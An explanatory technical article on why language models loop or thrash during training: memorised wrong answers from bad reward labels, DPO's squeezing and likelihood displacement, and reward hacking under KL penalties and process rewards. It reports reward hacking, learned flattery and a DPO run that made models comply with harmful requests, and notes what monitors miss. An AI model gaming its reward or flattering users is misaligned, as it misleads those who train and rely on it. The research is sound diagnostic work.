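The model reduces the problem to −½S = −12, where S is the area. It then writes that S is 48 and adds a tick. It multiplies −12 by −2, gets 24, and confirms that S = 24, but then gives 48 as the final answer and writes that it keeps writing 48 by accident. More corrections follow, some in capitals, and most end in another 48. At one point the text attributes the error to a demon and suggests accepting 48 and moving on. The answer for the user correctly derives S = 24, but gives the area as 48 on the next line.

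Anthropic suggests that the wrong reward created a conflict between an answer that the model had internalised and its correct reasoning.

This combination of correct working and a wrong result is easy to explain in reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that calculates 24 and then gives 48 gets the same reward as one with a false calculation that leads to 48. Training therefore doesn't push the model to replace the correct working, which also leads to rewards on many other problems. A long, thrashing answer also gets the full reward if it ends in 48, so training on the wrong label could preserve the thrashing.

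The thrashing is unlikely to have started with an arithmetic slip that the model then copied from its own text. Anthropic traced the 48 using an attribution graph, which maps how features inside the network contribute to a particular output, and found a "say 48" feature that was active before the model had calculated anything or written a 48. Copying could still have helped to keep the thrashing going.

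The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another network's internal activity in words. For one token of the problem statement, the oracle described the model as recognising a classic geometry problem and produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48". These descriptions support the idea that the model had memorised the answer, but they can't show where it learned it. The wrong reward is a likely source, though a similar problem in the pretraining text, with 48 as its correct answer, might also have contributed.

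Both analyses concern a single transcript. A stronger test would be to switch off the "say 48" feature and check whether the model then writes 24 and stops. Another would be to change a number in the problem so that the correct answer becomes, for example, 30. If the model still wrote 48, the 48 would have to come from memory and not from the calculation.

The usual loop detectors would probably miss this text because, in the published excerpts, mostly only the number repeats, while the sentences around it change. To detect thrashing, a program would have to extract each stated answer and count how often a rejected answer reappears.

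### Memorisation without a wrong label

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview extended the explanation from memorised answers to memorised sequences in general, because the model also thrashed on variable names in code.

A model could face conflicting signals even if its training data contained no mistakes. Suppose it has seen a certain piece of code thousands of times, always with a variable called "count". A user's program contains nearly the same code but calls the variable "total". The model can work out from the program that it needs "total", while the memorised sequence leads to "count". Cleaning the labels would not remove this conflict between memorised pattern and current context, because every training example was correct for its own program.

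A wrong label is therefore one of several ways to create the necessary memory. Thrashing on the final answer to a maths problem should still raise more suspicion of a wrong label than thrashing on a variable name, because the reward depends directly on that answer. An engineer can easily check by comparing the stored label with several independent solutions. If the label is the value the model keeps slipping into and the solutions agree on the other value, the label is probably wrong.

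The outcome of thrashing also varies. In the triangle example, the model ends up with the wrong answer. In most of the Mythos Preview cases, Anthropic observed that the model recovered and completed its task or answered correctly. Occasionally it stopped trying to avoid the wrong word and returned an empty result, such as an empty list. A monitor that reads only final answers would miss the recoveries and could mistake the empty results for a formatting problem.

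Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts in the training of Mythos Preview, a rate around 70% lower than in the training of Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6. The decline alone isn't evidence that fewer labels were wrong, because the model could also have memorised less or recovered too quickly for the behaviour to count as thrashing. Anthropic did not expect either model to thrash at an appreciable rate outside training.

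### How many wrong labels would thrashing reveal?

In Opus 4.6, thrashing often occurred on problems with a wrong label, but neither system card gives the share of wrong labels that led to thrashing.

The low frequency does set a limit on that share. Among transcripts from wrongly labelled problems, the proportion with thrashing can't exceed

share of all transcripts with thrashing ÷ share of all transcripts from wrongly labelled problems

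Suppose that 1% of the transcripts in a training run came from problems with wrong labels, and that 0.01% of all transcripts contained thrashing, as with Mythos Preview. Even if every case of thrashing involved a wrong label, only 1% of the transcripts from those problems would contain thrashing. In the rest, the model would either give the wrong answer or give the correct answer and earn no reward.

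Thrashing is more likely to reveal a wrong label if every answer to a problem is checked rather than a single transcript, because reinforcement learning samples many answers to each problem. If each of 64 answers had an independent 1% chance of thrashing, at least one would thrash for 47% of the wrongly labelled problems. But 1% was the upper limit, and thrashing may well be concentrated in a few problems that the model has memorised especially well. A lower rate or such concentration would reduce the share of wrong labels that thrashing could reveal.

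A rare symptom can still help locate wrong labels. Suppose again that 1% of all transcripts come from wrongly labelled problems, as do 30% of the transcripts with thrashing. A transcript with thrashing would then be 30 times as likely as an average one to come from a wrongly labelled problem, even though most thrashing had another cause. It would make sense to start by inspecting the problems that produced thrashing. Anthropic's word "often" can't be converted into a percentage like the 30% here, and the later finding about memorised sequences suggests that the proportion depends on the model and the mixture of tasks.

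These estimates also depend on the stage of training. Early on, a model may not yet have memorised a wrong answer, so nothing conflicts with its calculation. Late in training, the memory may be so strong that the model gives 48 without thrashing or adapts its working to fit. Thrashing would then be most common in between, when memory and calculation have roughly equal influence. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and the two cards don't describe how the rate changed during training. If it is right, searching only the final checkpoint would miss many of the labels that caused thrashing earlier.

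### Emotional language is a poor substitute

A monitor that looked for signs of distress, such as the outbursts in thrashing transcripts, instead of counting rejected answers would probably find mostly other things. In Opus 4.6, Anthropic identified a feature representing panic and anxiety that was active in cases of thrashing. The feature was also active in many long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress, and the company estimates that it was genuinely active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. That is roughly 15 times the thrashing rate implied for the same model, so at least 14 out of 15 of these episodes must have had another cause.

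A frustration feature was active in some thrashing transcripts, but also when the model was stuck on a difficult problem. In one example, it tried to evaluate an integral, I, and after several lines of algebra arrived at I = I. Its reasoning was circular, but it had no wrong answer to resist. A third feature, for self-deprecating remarks about misspeaking or mistyping, was active in many thrashing transcripts. It fits the behaviour more closely because it concerns a mismatch between the intended and written words.

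For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged the internal representations of emotions over 40 examples of thrashing. Those for stubbornness and outrage rose sharply when the model first gave the incorrect answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Those for calm and contentment did the opposite. This order suggests that the signs of distress follow the slip, so the distress is unlikely to cause it. It also means the network reacts to its mistake almost at once, even though it can't stop repeating it.

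### Changing an answer for a reason

Later system cards report a more common behaviour that can look like thrashing. A transcript in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, shows the model deciding which host names a program should treat as local. It settles on two forms of "localhost", calls the decision final, reconsiders whether to add ".local", and then announces another final decision. It repeats this several times, in an increasingly irritated tone, before returning to the original two.

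In the triangle example, the model's calculation gave 24 throughout and only its statement of the result was wrong, whereas in the host-name example the decision itself changes. Claude Opus 5 provides a clearer example of a changing decision. Anthropic gave it a probability problem with two defensible interpretations, one leading to 1/3 and the other to 2/5. The model found arguments for both, put the odds at about even, and changed its mind 30 times before committing to one.

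The mixture calculation fits this transcript better than it fits the triangle. A model that gives each of two answers a probability near one half will answer differently in different samples, and it can also contradict itself within one sample if it reconsiders repeatedly. Contradictory labels could have produced this even split, for instance if some ambiguous training problems used one interpretation and others used the second. But the problem is ambiguous, so the model could be undecided without any conflict in its training data.

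Anthropic measures this behaviour as sustained uncertainty, defined as at least 10 reversions in a transcript, where a reversion means the model commits to an answer and then changes it. The rate exceeded 10% early in post-training (the training that follows pretraining) for Opus 4.8 and never exceeded 4% for Opus 5. If a model combined that 4% with the thrashing rate of Mythos Preview, at most one in 400 transcripts with at least 10 reversions would contain thrashing. Counting changed answers alone would therefore mostly find ordinary indecision. A better filter would look for cases where the calculation keeps giving one value but the model states another.

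Sustained uncertainty can also decline without direct training against it. For Opus 4.8, both uncertainty and outbursts of frustration had decreased by the end of post-training. Anthropic had not penalised the model for expressing either in its reasoning, and so believes the uncertainty itself decreased, not just its expression. A high rate of uncertainty early in a run may therefore reflect tasks the model hasn't yet learned to do, and it would be premature to blame contradictory labels.

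Outbursts and uncertainty don't always occur together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reports that Mythos 5 had more outbursts than Opus 4.8 but no increase in sustained uncertainty. Anthropic was still unsure of the root cause. For Mythos 5.1, it found that highly uncertain responses with repeated reversions were three to five times as likely to express distress. This confirms a connection, but other causes remain quite possible.

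In the Mythos 5.1 results, broken or impossible tasks were estimated to account for only about 1% of distress, and the rest occurred on tasks that were hard or hard to verify. Distress is a broader category than thrashing, so the share of thrashing that comes from bad labels could be different. The figure may also be low because of earlier repairs, since Anthropic has used signs of distress to find badly framed tasks. Even so, an engineer who inspected this model's distressed transcripts would rarely find a task that needed fixing.

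## What does preference training such as DPO do to a model's text?

SFT only raises the probability of its target answers, whereas DPO also lowers the probability of rejected ones. Lowering an answer's probability doesn't determine what the model will write instead, so the probability can move to text that appears in neither the preferred nor the rejected answer. That text may be a repetition loop or a fluent answer that means the opposite of the preferred one.

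### What the loss constrains

DPO compares how far each answer's log probability has moved from its value in the reference model:

gap = change for the preferred answer − change for the rejected answer

loss = −log σ(β · gap)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting for which 0.1 is a common value. The gap is zero at the start of training, so the loss begins at log 2, or about 0.69. Each training step then moves the weights in the direction

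β · (1 − σ(β · gap)) · (∇log p(preferred) − ∇log p(rejected))

∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. The factor in front shrinks as the gap grows, which slows the updates. With β at 0.1, it falls from 0.05 at the start to about 0.012 once the gap reaches 20.

The DPO loss does not determine how likely either answer becomes. Suppose training raises the preferred answer's log probability by 5 and lowers the rejected answer's by 15 in one model, while in another it lowers the preferred answer's by 30 and the rejected answer's by 50. Both models have a gap of 20 and a loss of 0.13, but in the second, the preferred answer is about ten trillion times less likely than before training.

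Contradictory preferences don't have to make this worse. Suppose 60% of annotators preferred answer A to answer B and 40% preferred B. The average loss is then

−0.6 · log σ(β · gap) − 0.4 · log σ(−β · gap)

The loss is lowest where σ(β · gap) = 0.6, a gap of about 4 when β is 0.1. If all the annotators had preferred A, the loss would have no minimum, and training would keep widening the gap. Disagreement about the same pair therefore limits how far DPO pushes the two answers apart. A long run on perfectly consistent pairs could do more damage to the text.

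### The squeezing effect

Suppose a model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step pushes down the last one. The step changes the scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. With a step size of 1, the last token's score falls by 1 minus its probability, and every other token's score rises by that token's own probability. Softmax then multiplies each probability by e to the power of the change in its score and rescales the results to sum to one.

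| Token | Before | Change in score | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | +0.70 | 2.01 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.20 | +0.20 | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.09 | 1.09 | 0.06 |
| Last | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.37 | 0.002 |

The second token became less likely, although the step did not target it, because its score rose less than the first token's. The first token's probability rose by 0.10, and less than a tenth of that came from the token the step was meant to suppress.

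*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect. The paper proves that, for a simple classifier with fixed inputs to its last layer, the suppressed token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens and when the suppressed token was already unlikely. Both conditions are common in DPO. A fine-tuned model is usually confident about the next token, and many preference datasets contain off-policy answers, which people or other models wrote and the model itself would rarely produce.

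Pushing down a likely token has a very different result. If the step in the example targets the first token, that token's probability falls to about 0.60, and the other three rise to about 0.28, 0.11 and 0.012.

A single squeezing step makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. The most likely token at that position stays the most likely, so greedy decoding would still pick it. For the two leading tokens in the table, the step has the same effect on their odds as lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.71. Since models loop more at low temperatures, this is one way DPO could increase looping without teaching the model any repetitive text. One test is to sample the pre-DPO model at a lower temperature, which should produce similar loops if squeezing is the cause. The test is imperfect because many steps on different prompts can also change which token is most likely.

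### Why the upward push doesn't cancel it

The calculation leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. If both pushes act on the same position after the same text, the squeezing cancels. Pushing up the second token and pushing down the last would change the four scores by 0, +1, 0 and −1, and the first token's probability would fall from 0.70 to 0.52.

This cancellation doesn't last for the whole answer. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives the example of one answer that begins "I think" and another that begins "I don't believe". Once the answers differ, the model predicts each one's next token from a different context, so the upward and downward pushes no longer act on the same prediction. The squeezing can then build up over the rest of a long answer.

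Ren tested this on a toy model with 16 tokens, which predicted each token from the one before it. The training sequences were random, so there was no real preference to learn. When training only pushed the probability of sequences up, the model's predictions became flatter. When it also pushed the probability of another random sequence of the same length down equally hard, the predictions became more concentrated. The experiment supports the claim that squeezing still happens when training pairs a push down with a push up, but real answers share much more text than random sequences do.

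### Where the probability goes in real models

Ren and Sutherland followed the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets and regularly measured the log probability of many possible answers to 500 of the prompts. These included the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and shuffled words.

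The preferred answer's probability rose steadily during SFT, but during DPO it rose briefly at most and then fell. The rejected answer's probability fell faster, so the gap between the two kept widening, as intended. The rephrasings also became less likely, as did the shuffled words, which bore little resemblance to anything in the training pairs.

To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's most likely next token at every position of the preferred answer. The summed log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the training data). SFT had produced a smaller rise for the preferred answers themselves, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a sentence, because each was predicted from the preferred answer's actual text up to that point. But the measurement shows directly that the model was giving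 more probability to the tokens it already ranked as most likely.

They suggest that this is why models repeat simple phrases after DPO. As the distribution narrows, sampling is less likely to move away from a common phrase, and each repetition makes the next more likely. The thesis includes two such answers from DPO-trained models. One repeatedly thanks the user for "using me", and the other is a long series of questions that begin "What if it makes you" and end in different adjectives.

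There is less evidence for this last step than for squeezing. The researchers didn't measure how the loop rate changed as the probability became concentrated. They had AI judges compare answers to 1,000 test questions, and excluding degenerate answers left slightly fewer than 1,000 comparisons. Looping was therefore uncommon even in models with strong squeezing, so a developer can't infer from a lack of loops that the preferred answers have kept their probability.

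### When the opposite answer gains

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log probability of the preferred answers while the loss improves. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used a single prompt and answers of one token. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT, the researchers trained each model by DPO to prefer one word to another. They repeated this with ten different prompts and averaged the largest fall in the preferred word's probability:

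| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "yes" and "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |

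In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", so the result is mostly harmless even though it looks like the worst failure. When the two words had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

These results may seem to contradict the cancellation described earlier, since both words follow the same prompt. The difference is that training also changes the network's hidden state, which the softmax example held fixed. A token's score is the dot product of the hidden state with a vector belonging to that token. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction

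vector of the preferred token − vector of the rejected token

Suppose each word's vector has two coordinates, one for how strongly it negates and one for how common it is as a reply. Let "never" be (3, 0), "no" be (2, 1) and "yes" be (−2, 1). Training to prefer "no" to "never" moves the hidden state by (−1, 1), towards less negation and more common replies. The score of "never" changes by −3, that of "no" by −1 and that of "yes" by +3. The margin of "no" over "never" grows by 2, which lowers the loss, but "yes" is the only word whose score rises.

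The coordinates are invented, and real vectors have thousands of them. But in real vectors too, if two answers are alike, the difference between their vectors can point in a direction unrelated to what makes the preferred answer good.

### Scoring pairs before training

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred answer, taken just before it predicts each token, and let H⁻ be the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

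CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The first term is a dot product, which is large when the two sums point the same way, and the second is the squared length of H⁺. The score is zero if the sums are identical and strongly negative if they are at right angles. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

To test the prediction, the researchers took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and this order held exactly for every model tested on the UltraFeedback dataset. In the groups with the lowest scores, the preferred answers gained probability. Two simpler measures failed to predict the losses. One was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and the second compared only the final hidden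 states. Two answers can therefore differ a lot in wording and still be similar enough to the model that the preferred one loses probability.

The score also depends on length. Hidden states from different answers usually point in roughly similar directions, so a rejected answer that is much longer than the preferred one adds many positive terms to the score. For filtering, the researchers used a version of the score that corrects for length.

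In their theory, contradictory data can contribute to displacement. If the preferred answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to another, training on the second prompt can lower that answer's probability on the first. But prompts with no contradictory preferences can have the same effect, and a single consistent pair is enough to cause displacement. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is therefore poor evidence of conflicting labels. The CHES score is more useful because it identifies the pairs a developer should inspect.

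### A failure that reads well

Razin and colleagues found a more serious case in safety training, when they tried to make two models that already refused many unsafe requests refuse more. They sampled two answers from each model for every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, they used a reward model to choose between the two.

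DPO had the opposite of its intended effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing. In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both of the model's answers were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal over another moved probability away from refusals in general, much as training it to prefer "no" over "never" had raised the probability of "yes".

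A detector for degenerate outputs would probably miss this failure. The answers that gained probability complied with harmful requests, and such answers can be well-formed and of normal length. The training loss would not reveal the problem either, because it was improving. A falling log probability for the preferred answers would be a clue, but it also occurs in successful DPO runs. To find out whether the displacement is harmful, a developer has to test the behaviour that the training was meant to change, in this case by counting refusals.

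Filtering the data prevented the drop. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards giving the preferred answer a high probability, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. Filtering mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate, so the cause was the similarity of the answers, not any preference for harmful text.

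### Why unlearning breaks text more easily

Developers sometimes want a model to forget a text, for instance because it is private. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs SFT in reverse and lowers the probability of every token in that text. The model often ends up producing gibberish, which the equations above help explain.

Gradient ascent reverses the push that SFT applies to a target token. The push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it gets stronger as the token becomes less likely and is close to its maximum where squeezing is most severe. No preferred answer offsets it, and there is no minimum at which training would settle. The text to be forgotten also contains ordinary words and grammar, which the network produces with the same weights it uses for everything else, so continued pushing is likely to damage those too.

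Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It keeps only the rejected half of DPO:

loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · change)

The change is that of the unwanted text's log probability relative to the reference model. Compared with gradient ascent, the strength of the push is

2 · σ(β · change)

With β at 0.1, this is 1 at the start, 0.54 after the log probability has fallen by 10, and 0.013 after it has fallen by 50. If a push of a given strength always lowers the log probability by the same amount, the total fall grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The push never reaches zero, so NPO delays a breakdown but doesn't rule one out.

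DPO also weakens its updates, but it does so as the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers widens. If both answers become less likely at the same rate, the gap doesn't change and the updates continue at full strength. NPO weakens its updates as the unwanted text itself becomes less likely.

A model can produce gibberish after unlearning even when its training examples don't conflict, because they may all train it to produce less of one text without specifying what should replace it.

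### Remedies for squeezing and displacement

Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, so one remedy is to make it more likely before DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland did this by running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one that had learned only the preferred answers, winning 47% of the judges' votes. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The probability of the most likely tokens also rose more slowly, and Ren reports fewer degenerate answers but gives no rate. The method is risky if the rejected answers are harmful, because the model first learns to produce them. Ren suggests training on a range of acceptable alternatives instead.

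A second remedy is to use on-policy pairs, which are pairs of answers sampled from the model itself. These answers are already likely under the model, so pushing one down spreads probability out, as in the example where the step targeted the first token. But Razin and colleagues' failing safety runs also used on-policy pairs, while a set of human-labelled answers from various other models caused no displacement in the same experiment. On-policy sampling can make the two answers too similar, because a model that nearly always refuses will often produce two refusals. Ideally, both answers should be likely under the model and clearly different from each other.

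New answers also need new labels, and an existing judge model may not label them accurately. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a preference model on answers from systems such as GPT-4 and Llama, then tested it on pairs of answers from their own model. Its choices matched those of human assessors only 56% of the time, so preferences labeled this way would be close to random.

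A newer approach changes the optimiser rather than the data. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) shift the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, compute the gradient there, and apply it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. They shift only the output layer, which adds about 2–3% to the training time.

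Their analysis splits the model's error, the difference between its probabilities and the label, into independent components. One step multiplies each component by about

1 − s · (λ + r · λ²)

Here s is the step size, λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction, and r is the strength of the correction. For a rejected answer s is negative, so the error grows, fastest where the curvature is high. The correction slows this growth if r is also negative. With s and r both at −0.5, a component with a curvature of 0.4 grows by 16% per step instead of 20%, while one with a curvature of 0.1 grows by 4.75% instead of 5%. The method therefore acts mainly on the directions that cause the squeezing.

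In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the new method raised the probability of the preferred answers and kept the most confident predictions from becoming more confident. On a summarisation task, Pythia's win rate against its SFT version rose from 84% to 90%. Luo and colleagues also repeated the safety experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. On the test prompts, the model refused 72% of requests before training, 71% after ordinary DPO, 75% with the new method, 78% with CHES filtering and 88% with both.

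Ordinary DPO did much less harm here than in Razin and colleagues' original experiment. It lowered Gemma's refusals on the training prompts by about 4 percentage points, compared with 26 in theirs. The damage evidently depends on settings such as training length and learning rate as well as on the preference pairs. The new method adds a shift whose size must be set, and on a dialogue dataset, too large a shift gave worse results than ordinary DPO. These tests measured preferences and refusals, so they don't show how much the method would reduce looping.

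### Using DPO to remove loops

DPO can also reduce looping, as it did when Liquid AI used looping answers as the rejected ones. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a similar use in software for a bank.

Their model used greedy decoding to turn program code into descriptions of business rules, lists of method calls, and diagrams in a simple markup language. Each task had its own kind of loop. The model restated the same few rules under new numbers, listed one method again and again, or closed the same block of a diagram indefinitely. Loops affected 75–80% of test runs and could extend processing time from 28 minutes to as much as 160.

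For each task, Wang and colleagues built pairs from a correct answer and a version in which one passage was repeated 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. DPO on these pairs significantly reduced repetition in all three tasks and brought processing times back to normal. A presence penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, worked only for the business rules. That may be because a correct diagram has to close many blocks with the same word, so the penalty also discourages necessary repetition. With DPO, the model can learn from the pairs how much repetition is correct. DPO took 15–18 hours of GPU time per task, and the developers expect to retrain when new kinds of loop appear.

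The softmax calculation may explain why the same method can narrow a model's predictions in one case and stop it from looping in another. A looping answer consists largely of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, so training against them shifts probability to the alternatives. This works best near the start of the loop. If the token that begins a repetition has a probability of 0.50 and its two competitors have 0.30 and 0.20, a step of size 1 lowers it to 0.32. Deep inside the loop, where the next token might have a probability of 0.95, the same step lowers it only to about 0.946. Pairs with just two repetitions, or pairs that target the first token of the loop as Liquid AI's later method does, should therefore be more useful than pairs that differ only after many copies.

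Such pairs can still cause displacement. The looping answer is longer than the clean one and shares most of its text, and both properties tend to raise the uncorrected CHES score. A developer who trains against loops should also check that the clean answers aren't losing probability.

When loops appear after DPO, the most informative check is how probable the rejected answers were under the reference model, the model before DPO. If their probabilities were very low, squeezing is a plausible cause, and using rejected answers with higher probabilities should help. If their probabilities were high and they contained no loops, something else is probably the cause. For example, the model may already have been looping after SFT, with no preference pair to discourage it.

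## Does reward hacking show up as repetition or odd text?

Reward hacking shows up as repetitive or odd text only when such text scores well, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not anyone would want to read them. For example, a reward that adds points for every reasoning step can lead a model to repeat the same step. If the reward comes from people who like to be agreed with, the model may learn flattery, which a loop detector wouldn't flag.

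### How the KL penalty keeps text readable

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which lowers an answer's reward if the answer is unlikely under the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it when training GPT-2 on human judgments.

In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the penalty was part of the goal, because human labelers judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive in tone. The researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. One experiment replaced the labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, whose score was the log odds that a text was positive. Such a classifier is unlikely to give a low score to a string of positive words just because it makes no sense. The researchers note that optimising this score without a constraint would lead to incoherent text.

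The penalised objective has an exact solution. If p_ref is the reference model's probability for an answer and λ is the weight of the penalty, the best possible model gives that answer a probability proportional to

p_ref · exp(score ÷ λ)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference model as a prior and the score as evidence for updating it. Without the KL penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, which the paper calls distribution collapse.

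Suppose the reference model writes a good answer with probability 0.2, gibberish with probability one in a million, and an ordinary answer otherwise. The reward model scores the good answer 1 and the ordinary one 0, but because of a quirk it gives the gibberish 3. The best model then depends on λ:

| λ | Good answer | Ordinary answer | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
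| 0.1 | 0.04% | under 0.01% | 99.96% |

Weakening the penalty first helps and then ruins the model. Gibberish overtakes the good answer when its advantage in score exceeds

λ · log(p_ref of the good answer ÷ p_ref of the gibberish)

The logarithm is about 12.2 here and the advantage is 2, so the change comes at a λ of about 0.16.

A loop needs a much smaller advantage than gibberish does, because the reference model also assigns high probability to continuing a repetition. If it gives every token in another copy of a 20-token step a probability of 0.99, the penalty for that copy is at most 0.2λ. The penalty for 20 gibberish tokens, at a probability of one in a million each, could be 276λ. A penalty strong enough to rule out gibberish may therefore barely discourage loops.

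A stronger penalty also has a drawback. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that researchers commonly add the penalty to stabilise training, preserve fluency and limit reward hacking, but that with the penalty in place, a model near its optimum has to give up some average reward to make bad outputs rarer.

The KL curve isn't always a good warning either. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted λ automatically to hold the KL near a target, raising λ by up to 2% per update when the KL was too high. In such a run, a hack might barely move the KL, and a steady rise in λ would be the clearer sign.

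### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of annotators. They optimized against a proxy reward model and scored the results with the gold one. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

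For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on things like the size of the proxy model and its training data. The peak is where log d = a/b − 1, and the score is back at its starting value where log d = a/b. The KL at that point is e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, for example, the model is at its best at a KL of about 106 and has lost all its gains by about 786.

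In these experiments, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score at a given KL than runs without one, but Gao and colleagues measured no improvement in the gold score at that KL. Larger trained models also overoptimized, with gold scores that peaked at a similar KL to those of smaller models and a similar gap between the proxy and gold scores.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same shape without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they fitted the formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. They also tried correcting the objective for answer length, since longer answers are an easy way to win comparisons. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but it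 didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Length is evidently only one of the features these methods over-reward.

It is less settled how much preference data a given distance requires. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues varied the size of the preference dataset but did not identify an explicit law for it, and later studies have often treated the proxy as given.

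The curve relates quality to distance but doesn't show what the text looks like. Past the peak, a model might be writing gibberish or polished answers that are wrong. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observed a decline in story quality that could occur while the text stayed readable. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on a single criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development, with a judge comparing the stories. The stories kept improving on the trained criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

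Their analysis suggests why a judge stops being useful. Have it choose the better of two answers from the model. The expected gain in quality over a random choice is

gain = average difference in quality × judge's skill

where skill is the judge's chance of picking the better answer minus one half, with larger differences counting for more. If answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.04. It shrinks to zero if all the answers become equally good or bad, and a repetition score might pick that up if they also become alike. But if the model learns to write answers that mislead the judge, so that it is right only 40% of the time, the gain is −0.02. Training then makes the stories worse even though they may still be varied and well-formed.

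### Rewards that pay for repetition

The clearest visible examples of reward hacking come from training with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two existing process reward models, a standard one (PRM) and one that learns to rank steps (PQM). In both runs, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The answers became very long, and their repetition score neared its maximum of 1.

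That score is the fraction of word pairs that repeat an earlier pair in the same answer, or the same fraction for word triples, whichever is larger. Long answers reuse common phrases, so a moderate score is weak evidence of degenerate text, but ordinary mathematical writing doesn't score close to 1.

One of the published answers, to a problem about an arithmetic sequence, correctly derives that the first term plus four times the common difference is 9. It then makes a mistake, starts over, and repeats lines about solving "the first 9 terms". Another sets up a counting problem about people who own diamond rings and golf clubs, then abruptly switches to repeated requests for the maximum and minimum of an unrelated function. The loops that Pipis and colleagues traced to hard steps kept returning to the original problem. Two examples can't establish a rule, but a loop on an unrelated subject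 is a reason to check the reward.

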